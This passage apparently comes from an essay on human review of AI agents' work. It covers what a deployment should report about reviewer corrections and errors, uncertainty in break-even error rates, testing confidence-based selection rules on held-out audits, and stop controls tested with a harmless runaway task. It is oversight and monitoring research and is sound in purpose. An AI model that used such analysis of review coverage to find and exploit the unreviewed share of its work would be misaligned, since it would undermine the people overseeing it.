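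The calculation needs accurate inputs, but c and b will differ between kinds of work, and an agent's stated confidence may be a poor estimate of its chance of error. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence levels in the clinical audits, and under the READY selection rule it could qualify only by sending every case to a person. An organisation also needs to review a small random sample of the work it normally skips, including kinds with a negative expected gain, or it won't notice when error rates in that work change.

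### What a deployment should report

An organisation that relies on human review could report the following for each version of its agent:

- the agent's error rate before review, with separate figures for the cases people review and the cases they skip
- the share of errors that review corrects and the share of right outputs it spoils, broken down by severity
- the number of severe errors that reached reviewers and the number that got past them
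- the share of work that people review, the rule for selecting it, the time each review takes and the delay it causes
- the other checks in place, and how many errors reviewers caught that those checks had missed

A report should give the number of cases behind each rate and a range of uncertainty. Suppose reviewers corrected 100 of 200 errors and spoiled 20 of 1,000 right outputs. These are the 50% and 2% used above, but with so few cases the break-even error rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 6%. If the agent's error rate is 5%, the organisation doesn't yet know whether review reduces errors. It has much less evidence about disasters, since even 3,000 actions without a disaster are compatible with a rate of one in 1,000.

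The organisation should also test its rule for selecting cases on work it didn't use to choose the rule. Chatrath and colleagues chose each confidence cut-off using half of the audits and tested it on the other half. When they chose cut-offs that only just met the target on the first half, 46% qualified on the second, compared with 95% when they required a margin of five percentage points. One system, GLM-5.2, had an estimated reliability of 76.2% on the second half but didn't qualify because its true reliability could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

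### Value beyond error counts

These figures don't measure every reason for human oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* notes that oversight lets users add their preferences and adapt to changing requirements, and that some researchers value it as a way to preserve human agency. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so people need to supervise it as it runs.

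An organisation can count some of these benefits by defining errors more broadly. If a user wants an aisle seat and the agent is about to book a window seat, changing the booking counts as a correction. A broader definition doesn't capture the benefit of agency, because someone may want to make a choice themselves even if the agent would have chosen the same thing.

The power to stop an agent is valuable partly because past error rates can't include a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. This is a good reason to keep a working stop control, but a much weaker reason to have a person approve every action. An organisation can test the stop control by starting a harmless runaway task and measuring how long staff take to notice and halt it. If an agent sends 20 emails a minute and staff need 15 minutes to stop it, 300 emails will go out first. In that case, approval before each batch might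 be worth the delay.

Legitimacy is harder to weigh against accuracy. A person whose benefits claim is refused may reasonably want a human to have made the decision, even if humans make more mistakes. Evaluators can count the extra mistakes, but they can't tell from the count whether a human decision is worth them. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewers from the first example would add about 96 wrong decisions per 10,000 claimants. The public might accept that for the sake of human judgment, but claimants receive human judgment only if reviewers have the time, information and authority to disagree with the agent.
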